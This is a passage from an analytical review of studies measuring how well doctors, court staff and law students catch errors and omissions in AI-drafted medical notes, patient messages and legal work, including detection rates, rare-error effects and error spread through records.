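O'Kane and colleagues suspected that omissions are especially hard to spot, and in the invented example of 100 notes, the doctor found 70% of the false statements but only 20% of the omissions. The gap was much smaller in Biro and colleagues' experiment, where physicians caught about a quarter to a third of each kind of error, as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe a preliminary study of 75 reviews in which clinicians checked AI-written medical summaries. When they had only the source documents to help them, they found 50.4% of the omissions.

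AI reviewers do detect omissions less reliably than other errors. Fox and colleagues tested eight designs of AI reviewer on pairs of notes, one sound and one with a single error. The AI scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, and guessing would give 50%. They suggest that missing omissions may be a weakness of machine reviewers rather than of review in general.

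The evidence from human reviewers is too limited to support much confidence in that. The omissions Biro and colleagues planted were warnings about two emergencies, which doctors train for years to recognise. A missing detail of family history may be much easier to overlook. Planted omissions are also tidier than real ones. When Fox and colleagues tried to delete facts from notes completely, 44% of the attempts failed, mostly because the fact remained elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. An AI scribe might drop an allergy from the allergy list but leave it in the history, and no published study has measured how often people notice that.

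Detection rates vary far more between individual reviewers than between the two kinds of error. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which twelve radiologists looked for missing words in reports, an easier task than noticing a missing fact, and their detection rates ranged from 42% to 92%. A hospital's average detection rate can therefore hide the fact that some doctors catch far fewer omissions than their colleagues, and those doctors sign their notes alone. It is not known whether experience explains the difference, and the best evidence that experience matters is the one physician in Seoul who kept the splint.

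Clinicians can miss errors even when they have the source. Bedi and colleagues' clinicians had the source documents and still missed half of the omissions. The signs of ketoacidosis were in the patient's own message, right above the draft. Sources chosen by the AI can even do harm. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the AI's citations supported its wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. Some may have found a citation convincing because the AI had already persuaded them. Still, a citation is a weaker check than a transcript, which records what people said whether or not the AI got it right.

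None of these experiments gave some reviewers more time than others, so they provide little evidence about the effect of time pressure. The physicians in Seoul spent about half a minute on each note and mostly caught the splint, while those in Pakistan had over twelve minutes per case and many still made mistakes.

Reviewers' understanding of their task may matter more. In *RadMatch* (2026), researchers asked four radiologists to mark every error in a set of radiology reports, without telling them how many errors had been planted. The radiologists logged an average of 2.7 errors in reports with three or four planted errors, 4.2 in reports with five to seven, and almost none in clean reports. If the errors they logged were the planted ones, they found between 60% and 90% of them, which is two or three times the rate of the physicians answering messages. The comparison is loose because the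 texts and specialties differ, but it suggests that doctors miss many errors they could find if they were looking for them.

The radiologists also judged 71% of the false findings they logged to be clinically insignificant, although the researchers had intended every planted error to matter. Doctors in other studies may likewise have noticed some of the "missed" errors and left them alone because they seemed unimportant. This could explain the misspelt medicine, but it is unlikely to explain the ketoacidosis error.

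### When errors are rare

Four of Biro and colleagues' 18 drafts (22%) were faulty, and half of the physicians in the Pakistani trial received faulty advice on three of their six cases. Real errors may be less common, in which case these results would have little bearing on practice.

A rate of 22% is not obviously too high for errors of any kind, since Fox and colleagues' strict audit found at least one error in 31.3% of scribes' notes. It is probably too high for dangerous errors, because the physicians at the University of California, Davis, thought 5.3% of their drafts contained something that could cause serious harm.

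But reviewers are likely to miss more errors when errors are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 mammograms in a session where half of the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. Biro and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their own study, where the physicians may have suffered a "vigilance decrement", or loss of alertness, because most of the drafts were sound.

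If clinicians reading drafts behave like those radiologists, a trial with many planted errors will overstate how many errors reach patients but understate the share that reviewers miss. For example, if half of 1,000 drafts contain an error and reviewers miss 12% of the errors, 60 reach patients. If only five drafts contain an error and reviewers miss 30%, one or two do. Patients are much safer in the second case because the drafts are better, even though the review is less reliable.

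Two studies with naturally rare errors had more encouraging results. In the Seoul study, the invented splint was the only false statement in 50 drafts, and five of six physicians caught it. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists read images with the help of an AI that was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, or 2.3%. Only 12 readings met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. However, doctors in both studies had to work through the case themselves. The Seoul physicians wrote their own note first, and the pathologists looked at the tissue. The rarity of errors may cause reviewers to miss more of them when they can approve fluent text without going back to the patient's case.

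A direct test would give two groups of physicians the same faulty drafts, at a rate of one in five drafts for one group and one in 50 for the other. It would be expensive because the second group would need to do many more reviews. In the study by Biro and colleagues, 20 physicians completed 360 reviews, 80 of which involved a faulty draft. At one faulty draft in 50, it would take 4,000 reviews to include 80 faulty ones.

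## Experiments on AI-assisted legal work

Most experiments on AI in legal work measure the quality of what participants hand in, so they can show whether AI improves a memo but not how many of the AI's mistakes the participants caught. The main exception is a study of default judgments, which courts enter against people who never respond to a lawsuit. The researchers separately identified the defects in each case file, so they could count how many the reviewers found.

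### An audit of 188 judgments

Debt buyers buy unpaid debts from lenders and try to collect them, often by suing. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases, so there is usually no opposing counsel to review the filings. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* that the court's staff check as many as 30,000 requests for default judgments a year. They estimate that a staff attorney has four minutes per case to verify more than a dozen legal requirements in files that average about 55 pages.

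Worledge and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment without AI help. Three law students independently checked each case, taking about 14 minutes per case on average, and the majority view counted as correct. In 4% of the cases, a defect should have prevented judgment, for example because the debt was too old to sue on. In 10%, the court should have reduced the amount, and in 32%, it should have required the debt buyer to correct errors before granting judgment. An earlier version of the study, *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments*, covered 100 judgments and reported 4%, 4% and 37%, so the share needing a reduction is especially uncertain.

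About half of this sample can give a detection rate, because the researchers drew it from all requests. A sample of granted judgments normally can't, since it leaves out the requests that the court refused. The court granted every request in that half, including six with defects that should have prevented judgment. It therefore caught none of the six, but with so few cases, its true detection rate for such defects could still be as high as 46%. The audit is less informative about smaller defects, because if the staff send a request back and the debt buyer corrects it, the final file looks clean.

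### Reviewing with an AI assistant

Worledge and colleagues then built the Default Assistant, an AI tool for the court's staff. For each requirement, the tool retrieves the most relevant pages of the file, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 picks out relevant quotes and tables. Ordinary software searches the file for each one, replaces it with the exact original text, and discards any that it can't find. The model then recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" and cites the remaining quotes in a short explanation. Users can open the original page with the passage highlighted. Checking quotes against the file largely prevents invented ones, but the tool can still pick the wrong quote or miss the page that matters.

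The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without the tool. After 80 minutes of training, each student reviewed 12 cases against a checklist of seven requirements, with a limit of ten minutes per case. If time ran out, the website marked the remaining requirements as satisfied. The analysis compares 204 reviews from each group, or 408 in total, but 66 students reviewing 12 cases each would have produced 792. The paper does not explain the difference.

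The assistant raised average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88% to 94%, and cut the time per requirement by 25.9%, from about 49 seconds to 37. The last three columns of the table below give the number of defects and how many each group found, calculated from the published rates.

| Requirement | Student alone | AI alone | Student with AI | Defects | Found alone | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
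| Last payment proven and recent enough | 78% | 87% | 88% | 32 | 29 | 31 |
| Balance proven | 86% | 94% | 95% | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Debtor's address proven | 85% | 89% | 92% | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Each sale of the debt proven | 88% | 92% | 93% | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% | 0 | – | – |
| Valid sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% | 0 | – | – |
| Request matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% | 18 | 11 | 17 |

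Students with the assistant beat both the unaided students and the AI alone on six of the seven requirements. On the seventh, whether the debt buyer had requested more than it originally sued for, they did worse than the AI alone. The published figures imply that, over all 1,428 decisions, the unaided students made 167 errors, the AI alone 106, and the students with the assistant 91. The combination therefore passes the strict test for complementarity, but its advantage over the AI alone is 15 errors, or about one percentage point, and is not statistically significant.

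These accuracy figures combine two kinds of error, accepting a defective request and rejecting a sound one. Students with the assistant made 76 fewer errors than those without it, but 68 of these came from rejecting fewer sound items. The other eight were additional defects found, which raised the detection rate from 75% to 84%. Six of the eight came from the seventh requirement, where accuracy barely improved because the students also rejected more sound requests. This was the assistant's weakest result by accuracy, but the most useful one for a defendant whom a debt buyer has asked to pay too much.

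On the other requirements, the differences in defects found are too small to mean much. For example, the assisted students found one defect fewer in the debtors' addresses. In the earlier version of the study, they also found one fewer in the balances, but this became one more after the researchers excluded a dozen cases. The right answers are also somewhat uncertain. Before the majority vote, the annotators agreed with each other on the last payment only 88% of the time, which was also the assisted students' accuracy.

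Worledge and colleagues report that the students caught most of the AI's 106 mistakes, which means at least 54. No more than 52 remained, so at least 39 of the students' 91 errors were on recommendations the AI had gotten right. The students corrected only 15 more recommendations than they made wrong. If they kept correcting and introducing errors at the same rates, their review would stop improving on the AI once its error rate fell from 7.4% to about 6%. Models newer than GPT-4.1 may already be that accurate.

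The unaided students did far better than the court had. In reviews of cases with a defect serious enough to prevent judgment, they caught the defect 8 times out of 11, and the assisted students caught it 9 times. The court had missed it in all six such cases. The students had a checklist, recent training and more time, and the unaided group used nearly six minutes per case. Checklists and time might therefore help the court more than the AI would, but the experiment did not test them separately.

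Worledge and colleagues suggest that the assistant could improve detection more under the court's usual time pressure, because unaided staff would miss more. Hurried staff might also accept its recommendations without looking at the quotes. The study lasted four hours, too short to show whether reviewers' trust in the tool grows over weeks of mostly correct advice. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court, and Stanford University (2026) reported in August that they were piloting and evaluating the tool.

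The researchers also changed defendants' names to suggest different races and genders. This altered the AI's accuracy by less than one percentage point, but they did not test whether the names affected the students' decisions.

### Quoted evidence and other aids to checking

The assistant helped most when reviewers had to search many pages for one fact. For the last payment, the balance and the debtor's address, errors fell by roughly half or more and review time by about 30%. Confirming a payment date in a highlighted sentence is faster than searching 55 pages for it. Evidence of the debtor's agreement is usually in one known place, and the time saved there was only 7%, which could be due to chance. Worledge and colleagues suggest using such assistants where people can verify an answer faster than they can find it.

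Quotes are better evidence that something is in a file than that it is missing. If the assistant cites a sworn statement of the debtor's address, the reviewer can read it. But if the assistant reports that no such statement exists, it has nothing to quote, so the reviewer has to search the file or trust the assistant. Even an accurate quote can mislead if another page of the file contradicts it.

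Still, these quotes seem safer than the outside sources the AI cited in Chanda and colleagues' study, because the assistant can quote only from the file the reviewer has to judge.

An older experiment also shows that the form of help matters. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) asked 206 law students to analyse complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit. Students saw AI highlighting in the text, a one-sentence AI summary, both or neither. Highlighting alone reduced the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone made no difference. The two together saved less time than highlighting alone, perhaps because highlighting showed students where to read but the summary added to their reading. Two of the four authors worked for Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software.

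Nielsen and colleagues also describe a 2021 study by Norkute and colleagues that comes closer to the review of drafts. Two legally trained employees checked AI-written summaries of complaints for accuracy and style. Their time per document fell from 148 seconds to 83 when the words that had most influenced the AI were highlighted. Highlighting the words that the summary shared with the complaint did not speed them up. The employees said that the first kind of highlighting made them trust the summaries more. If the summaries contain errors, that extra trust may lead reviewers to miss more of them.

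### Quality and invented material in finished work

Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and his colleagues ran the best-known trials of AI in legal drafting. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reported the first of these, in which GPT-4 made law students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently.

In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2026), Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues tested two newer kinds of AI tool. vLex's Vincent AI searches legal sources before it answers. OpenAI's o1-preview was a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, but it had no legal database to search. In autumn 2024, 127 law students each completed six assignments, two with Vincent, two with o1-preview and two without AI. These included a memo for a partner, a motion and a nondisclosure agreement. The graders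 did not know which tool a student had used. The two companies supplied their tools free but did not fund the study.

The figures below come from LawSites' *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) and Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*, which cover an early version of the study.

| | No AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
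| Improvement in quality, on tasks where it was significant | – | 8–15% | 10–28% |
| Time saved, on five of the six tasks | – | 14–37% | 12–28% |
| Pieces of invented material in the finished work | 4 | 3 | 11 |

Vincent and o1-preview both made the work clearer, better organised and more professional, except on the nondisclosure agreement, which neither tool improved. The o1-preview model also deepened the analysis in three tasks. Accuracy mostly did not improve, though o1-preview raised it on a task that involved analysing a single complaint, and Vincent lowered it on one task. This could make a partner's review harder, because partners may take clear, well-organised writing as a sign that an associate has been careful, and AI can improve the writing without making the legal content more accurate.

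With about 254 assignments in each condition, the difference between 11 inventions and 4 is suggestive but could still be chance, and the difference between 3 and 4 is too small to be meaningful. The counts cover only inventions that remained when the students submitted their work, so the trial gives a rough rate of errors after one stage of review, but no detection rate. The students could have caught almost none of o1-preview's inventions if it produced 12, or most of them if it produced 100. Both tools are two years old, so current rates could be quite different.

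### Using AI early or for revision

Schwarcz and three colleagues at Minnesota then tested whether students who use AI to digest legal materials become worse at applying the law themselves. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning* describes how about 100 law students worked through four tasks on an obscure area of property law. They first had 75 minutes to write a memo summarising a legal rule from five sources, and half of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then had ten minutes to answer six multiple-choice questions without AI or their materials. Next, they spent up to an hour writing a second memo, again without AI, that applied the rule to a client's situation. Finally, they all had 20 minutes to revise the second memo using AI.

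The students who used AI for the first memo finished sooner and wrote better memos, by 50% to 70% according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. These students also wrote better second memos, without AI, although the researchers had predicted the opposite. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better*, Schwarcz explains that the advantage on the second memo disappears after controlling for the quality of the first. He concludes that the AI had helped the students understand the law.

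Another possible explanation is that students who had used AI had better notes, since all students could consult their first memo while writing the second. The multiple-choice questions are a better test of understanding because students answered them without notes. The reported result for those questions is only that using AI did no harm.

The researchers also told the AI users to read the sources, check the AI's summary against them and ask follow-up questions. The encouraging result therefore applies to people with instructions and time to check. An associate who skips the sources may learn much less.

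In the revision task, students with weak memos improved them, while those with strong memos made theirs worse, as the formula for reviewers who introduce errors would predict. The task reversed the usual roles, since the student wrote the text and the AI proposed the changes. Schwarcz's explanation, which he calls speculation, is that tired students with only 20 minutes accepted small changes in wording that made their arguments less precise. He suggests that writers are badly placed to notice such changes because they already know what they meant.

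Part of the decline might have nothing to do with AI. A memo with a very high mark probably benefited from some luck in the grading, so it would tend to get a lower mark if it were graded again unchanged. No group revised without AI, so the trial can't show how much of the decline the AI caused.

An earlier study, *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis* (Choi and Schwarcz, 2023), found a similar pattern when it gave students GPT-4 for law exams. The weakest students did better with it, while the strongest did worse. But Schwarcz told the Association that in the trial of Vincent and o1-preview, the tools helped strong students too. He thinks the problem in the later trial may be specific to revising finished work in a hurry. If so, asking AI to polish a brief shortly before the filing deadline is risky, even when the lawyer who wrote it reads the result.

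### Students with training in verification

Armin Alimardani, a law lecturer at the University of Wollongong in Australia, trained students to use AI responsibly before they wrote an assignment on autonomous vehicles. The students practised checking AI output and got feedback. Of the 72 students on the course, 28 let him study their work. He reports in the Law Society Journal that several of the 28 submitted inaccurate or fabricated material from AI despite the training.

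Few of the sources were invented. More often, the source was real but did not support the claim. One student wrote that autonomous vehicles could remove up to nine in ten cars from urban areas. In the source, that figure applied to shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city. A reviewer who only checked that the source existed or contained the figure would have missed the error.

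Alimardani attributes these errors to what he calls "verification drift", in which people start out wary of AI but check less as they read more of its confident, mostly accurate prose. One AI user in *Looks Fine to Me* described a similar lapse. But Alimardani inferred the drift from finished assignments without watching the students check their work, so they may have been careless from the start. He also had no comparison group, and students misreport their sources without AI too. Training did not prevent such errors, but the study does not show whether it reduced them.

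Alimardani's own experience as a marker may be more informative. He initially missed several plausible inaccuracies and found them only by spending several hours on each assignment, checking every claim against its source. A partner reviewing a brief seldom has that much time. Alimardani concludes that for some tasks, using AI and then checking everything may take longer than ordinary research. That would undermine the case for letting AI run several steps before a human check, because in Demirer and colleagues' model that case depends on checking taking less effort than doing the work.

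### How far law students stand in for lawyers

All of these experiments except Norkute and colleagues' used law students. Students are a reasonable substitute for professionals at some review stages. Worledge and colleagues point out that law graduates often become court clerks, and that the Los Angeles court is considering giving default reviews to clerks. Schwarcz considers second- and third-year students fairly good proxies for first- and second-year associates, who produce many of the drafts that partners review.

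Law students are a poorer substitute for the partner who signs the document. An experienced litigator may recognise at once that a cited case doesn't support a point, and she has a reputation and a licence to protect. Schwarcz predicts that senior lawyers would get more out of AI because they are better at judging its output, but he has not been able to afford a trial with about 100 of them. Experience can also lead people to overrule a good AI, as happened in Dell'Acqua's experiment.

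Working conditions may affect how well people review documents more than credentials do. Students with a checklist and ten minutes caught serious defects that court staff with about four minutes had missed. An experiment that gave practising lawyers an afternoon without time pressure could therefore overestimate how well they review on an ordinary working day.

None of these studies planted an invented case or a misstated ruling in an AI-drafted brief and counted how many lawyers found it. The closest figure is from Worledge and colleagues, whose assisted students found 84% of defects, but those defects were in debt buyers' paperwork, and the students knew what to look for from the checklist. Lawyers reviewing a brief usually have no such list and must read the cited cases to find the hardest errors, so their detection rate is probably lower.

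## Documents followed through review and into later records

People in an experiment know they are being studied, so researchers who want to see how review works in routine practice can instead compare successive versions of the same document, from the machine's output to the signed text. The clearest such comparison uses dictated notes from 2016, before hospitals had generative AI.

### Dictated notes at three stages

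Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, followed 217 notes dictated by 144 physicians at two American health organisations. Speech-recognition software transcribed each recording, a professional transcriptionist edited the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers counted the errors in every version against their own careful transcript of the recording. They called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note, and so affect the patient's care, a bill or a lawsuit.

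| | Software's transcript | After the transcriptionist | After the physician signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 100 words | 7.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Notes with any error | 96.3% | 58.1% | 42.4% |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 63.6% | 14.7% | 7.8% |

The transcriptionists removed 91% of the significant errors, and the physicians then removed about half of those that were left. These figures are net of any errors the reviewers added, such as one transcriptionist's "hom" for "him", so the true detection rates may be slightly higher.

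The physicians had the harder job because they saw only the errors that a professional had already missed. They also reviewed the notes late. Half of the notes went unsigned for more than 23 hours after the text came back, and one went unsigned for 146 days.

Physicians seem to have checked drugs more carefully than anything else. Medication errors fell from 15 to 6 during their review, while errors in diagnoses fell only from 21 to 18 and errors in examination findings stayed at 15. The numbers are small, but a busy doctor might reasonably check the doses first.

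Some errors got past both reviewers. The software wrote "grown mass" for "groin mass", and the error remained in the signed note. In another note, an order for the opioid oxycodone lost the abbreviation for "as needed", which turned an optional dose into one every four hours.

When transcriptionists can't make out a word, they leave a marked blank for the physician to fill in. Sixteen signed notes (7.4%) still contained these blanks, and in three cases the missing word was clinically significant. The marked blanks should have been easy to spot, so the physicians most likely skimmed these notes or didn't read them.

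The error counts are probably too low at every stage. When two annotators checked the same 33 notes, each missed about 22% of the errors the other found.

The error rates are a poor guide to today's software, which recognises speech better but can also invent or leave out whole statements when it condenses a conversation. The division of labour between reviewers is more relevant. In September 2026, O'Kane and colleagues still gave a fall from 63.6% to 7.8% as the effect of human review on notes made with speech recognition. Those figures match the first and last columns of the table, so the fall reflects the work of two reviewers. An AI scribe's draft usually goes straight to the doctor, without the reviewer who caught most of the errors. If the physicians had removed the same share of significant errors from the raw transcripts as they did from the edited ones, about 240 would have remained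 instead of 21. They would probably have done better, since raw transcripts contain more obvious mistakes. Zhou and colleagues warned at the time that handing all the editing to clinicians might increase errors if they could not review their notes adequately.

### Which message drafts people use

Researchers have followed AI drafts differently at different stages. They mostly have logs that record whether someone used a draft and how much of it that person changed.

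In the New York study *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication*, 75 staff used 19.4% of their message drafts. The rate rose from 12% to 20% after the health system refined its instructions to the AI. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that received no response, so an unused draft was not necessarily read and rejected. Physicians preferred shorter drafts and clinical support staff preferred more empathetic ones, so a draft could also go unused because of its length or tone. Staff answered messages about 7% sooner with the drafts, although they took slightly more steps.

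An earlier study of 122 physicians, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, found that those with AI drafts spent longer reading messages, saved no time on replying, and sent longer replies. The extra reading time suggests that they looked at the drafts, but it can't show whether they checked them against the patient's chart.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in real-world pilots, AI drafts were little used and almost always needed editing before sending. But in Biro and colleagues' experiment, at least 35% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited.

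*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, a 2026 Dartmouth study by Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, collected 146,000 real exchanges between patients and clinicians and used nearly all of them to train models. The researchers then had AI models draft replies to test sets of 100 to 300 messages, some of them partly synthetic, and compared the drafts with replies that clinicians had written themselves. The hospital network did not allow the researchers to use their models on live messages, so no clinician edited these drafts for a waiting patient. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes the project as a study of a patient portal that uses AI to draft physicians' responses, which makes it easy to mistake the 146,000 exchanges for a log of AI drafts in use.

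Their measure estimates how much editing a draft would need. An AI judge looks for matching content in the draft and the clinician's reply. Write *p* for the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and *r* for the share of her own reply that the draft already covers. The score combines them as

*F* = 2*pr* / (*p* + *r*).

The best commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions about what clinicians usually include, had a *p* of 0.20, an *r* of 0.43 and an average score of 0.26. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret the average score as a 26% reduction in editing. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, told Dartmouth he would guess that a draft helps substantially only when the physician has to edit less than 30% of it, a standard these drafts are far from meeting.

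However, when the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another's, the score was 0.24, so a colleague's sensible reply would need about as much rewriting as Gemini's. Clinicians differ so much in what they write that heavy editing is poor evidence of errors in a draft.

In the study, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while models without special instructions or training did so in only 2%. Those models gave a medical assessment in 89% of their drafts, compared with 34% of clinicians' replies. In one example from Dartmouth, a 32-year-old woman taking an acid-reflux drug wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that she might need to change her diet because of the medication, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant. A reviewer could easily approve the diet advice because it reads like a complete answer.

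### What clinicians change in scribes' drafts

Doctors leave most of an AI-generated draft unchanged. In the University of California, Davis, pilot, Taylor and colleagues obtained editing figures from the vendor for 960 of the AI scribe's notes. The median note had 9% of its words changed, and 143 notes (14.9%) had no changes at all. Averages for individual physicians ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, 20 doctors used an AI scribe for 248 notes and mostly added text to its drafts. They added a median of 50 words per draft and deleted a median of zero. In total, they deleted about 5% of the words the AI had written. This is consistent with the audits in which omissions outnumbered false statements, since doctors fix omissions by adding text. It is also consistent with doctors adding their own findings without looking very hard for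 mistakes.

In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) read clinicians' edits because word counts don't show what the changes were about. They took 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, where doctors used AI scribes from two vendors, and divided the edits into 713 units of one or more sentences.

| Subject of the edit | Share of units |
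|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |
| Swaps between medical and everyday terms | 7.2% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |

One unit could belong to several categories. Most of the editing concerned clinical content, and little concerned style. One clinician changed "Keppra one pump BID" to "Keppra 500 mg BID", which gives the actual twice-daily dose of an epilepsy drug. Others changed a hospital stay to an emergency department visit, or corrected which joint was affected. Some made the draft less certain, for example by changing "due to" to "likely due to". After a negative blood test, one clinician replaced a draft's diagnosis of dermatomyositis, a disease of muscle and skin, with a suspected drug reaction.

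Many of these edits were probably corrections, but Guo and colleagues had no recordings and did not check whether either version was right. If a doctor replaced a correct dose with a wrong one from memory, the edit would still count as a medication change. The researchers also sampled only notes with edits, so their percentages describe what clinicians change when they edit a note. The data do not include errors that clinicians left in place.

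### Good drafts and unread drafts

A hospital can't tell from the log whether a doctor read an unedited note and found nothing wrong or signed it without reading it. Taylor and colleagues' figures fit either explanation. Their physicians found no fault in 68% of the drafts they rated, so all 143 notes that went unedited (14.9%) could have been free of faults. If those notes were typical of the scribe's output, about 46 would have contained some fault, and seven or eight an error that could cause serious harm. The true numbers are probably somewhere in between, since doctors must notice at least some of the bad drafts.

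Edits don't prove careful reading either. The three ear, nose and throat specialists in the pilot changed a median of 34% of the words in their notes, about four times as much as the family doctors, but gave all 26 drafts they rated a perfect score. With so few notes this may be a coincidence, but it suggests they were rewriting sound drafts to suit their specialty. Even a family doctor who changed only 2% of a note might have corrected the one dangerous line in it.

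Taylor and colleagues suggest watching the share of notes that go unedited, as an early sign that doctors are becoming less vigilant. A sudden rise would be worth investigating, but it could also mean that the vendor has improved the software. To find out whether the notes were getting better or the doctors were reading less, the hospital would have to compare a sample of the unedited notes with their recordings, perhaps every month. Recording how long each draft was open would take less work, but a doctor can leave a note on the screen while doing something else.

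### Errors that doctors report in trials

Randomised trials give the best evidence on whether scribes save time, because they choose at random which doctors use a scribe. They give much weaker evidence on errors.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial of 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, which began in November 2024. A third could use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a third could use a scribe called Nabla, and the rest worked as usual. Nabla reduced the time spent writing notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, while DAX made no significant difference. The trial measured inaccuracies by surveying users, who rated how often they noticed clinically significant ones on a five-point scale. The ratings averaged 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla, which corresponds to "occasionally". The most common inaccuracies were omissions and wrong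 pronouns, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. The trial recorded one mild adverse event.

Like the ratings in the Davis pilot, these answers include only errors that the doctors noticed. A doctor who reads every draft closely may report frequent inaccuracies while one who signs without reading reports none. If the doctors reviewed drafts less carefully as the two months went on, the software could appear to improve in the survey. The single adverse event is reassuring about immediate harm, but the physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, and a false entry may do no damage until somebody relies on it years later.

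*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes a Wisconsin trial that gave 66 clinicians access to an AI scribe in random order and also scored the notes. A random sample of 7,966 notes, apparently scored by an AI model, averaged 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy and 4.57 for thoroughness. Averages this high could still include a few dangerous notes. In another sample, professional coders rated how well notes matched the final billing diagnoses. Notes made with the scribe scored 6.87 out of 10, compared with 5.94 for notes that people had written alone. A closer match is useful for billing but does not show that the diagnoses were correct.

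Afshar and Baumann also point out that the vendor can change a scribe without telling the hospital, so the product in week 15 may differ from the one in week 2. Every two weeks, they check usage and documentation figures for sudden shifts, which they would investigate. However, undetected errors could increase without changing these figures.

Outside trials, hospitals often depend on the same kind of evidence. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* describes a rollout in which clinicians audited random samples of their own notes and reported the errors they found.

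### Text copied from note to note

Clinicians often begin a new note by copying text from an earlier signed one, which saves typing and keeps the patient's history in view. Any false statement in the copied text then appears under a new date and another doctor's signature. A later reader may see the same statement in four notes and assume that four doctors checked it.

Guo and colleagues warn that wrong details in a plausible AI draft are hard for later readers to detect and can spread. The problem predates AI. Zhou and colleagues cite a study that found more errors in electronic records than in paper ones, and suggest templates and copying as possible reasons.

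Each copy offers another chance to catch the mistake. If every doctor who copies a passage has a 20% chance of correcting a false line in it, the line has about a 33% chance of surviving five copies. A 20% chance may be realistic for a drug the patient has stopped taking, but it is far too optimistic for a false "lungs clear", which later doctors can't check. Even if a doctor corrects the newest note, the older copies stay in the chart, where another doctor may find them.

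Zhou and colleagues checked the later records of patients whose signed notes contained blanks and found no sign that the omissions had persisted. But there were only 16 such notes, and a doctor is less likely to copy an obvious gap than a fluent sentence with the wrong drug in it. In law, an invented case can similarly persist when a judge repeats it in an order.

### AI summaries in the record

Copying at least preserves the original wording. An AI summary selects and rephrases, and may give a remark more weight than its author intended. For example, a cancer specialist might mention recurrence only because the patient keeps asking about it, and write that it is unlikely. An AI summary could then list recurrence as a possible diagnosis, as if the doctor were seriously considering it.

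Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested what happens when a second AI system reads a record that already contains AI-written text. They used 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records that is too old to contain text written by a language model. For each admission, a "reader" model received all notes from before discharge and wrote the part of the discharge summary that recounts the hospital stay. The researchers compared its version with the one the patient's clinician had written.

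In the first experiment, a model called Qwen3.8-27B summarised the notes up to a given point, and the researchers inserted its summaries at random places in the record. The summaries made up 5% to 50% of the final text. Since extra length alone can distract a language model, the researchers also made versions with equal amounts of other text in the same places. In some versions this text was copied from the patient's earlier notes, and in others it was boilerplate with no facts about the patient.

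The main reader, Gemma-4-26B, did slightly worse with the AI summaries than with the copied passages. When the insertions made up a quarter of the record, its score on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the clinician's wording, was 0.66 percentage points lower, and the share of its claims that the clinician's version supported was 3.7 points lower. Liu and colleagues call the effect modest, about half as large as the variation from one run of the model to the next. But all seven readers scored lower on ROUGE-L, by 0.66 to 1.13 points, including Qwen when it read its own summaries.

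The difference came from the content of the AI summaries rather than their style. When Qwen rewrote the copied passages in its own words, the reader's ROUGE-L score hardly changed. With these summaries in the record, the reader wrote longer accounts with about four more claims each, and more of its claims had no counterpart in the clinician's version. The share of claims that contradicted the clinician barely changed.

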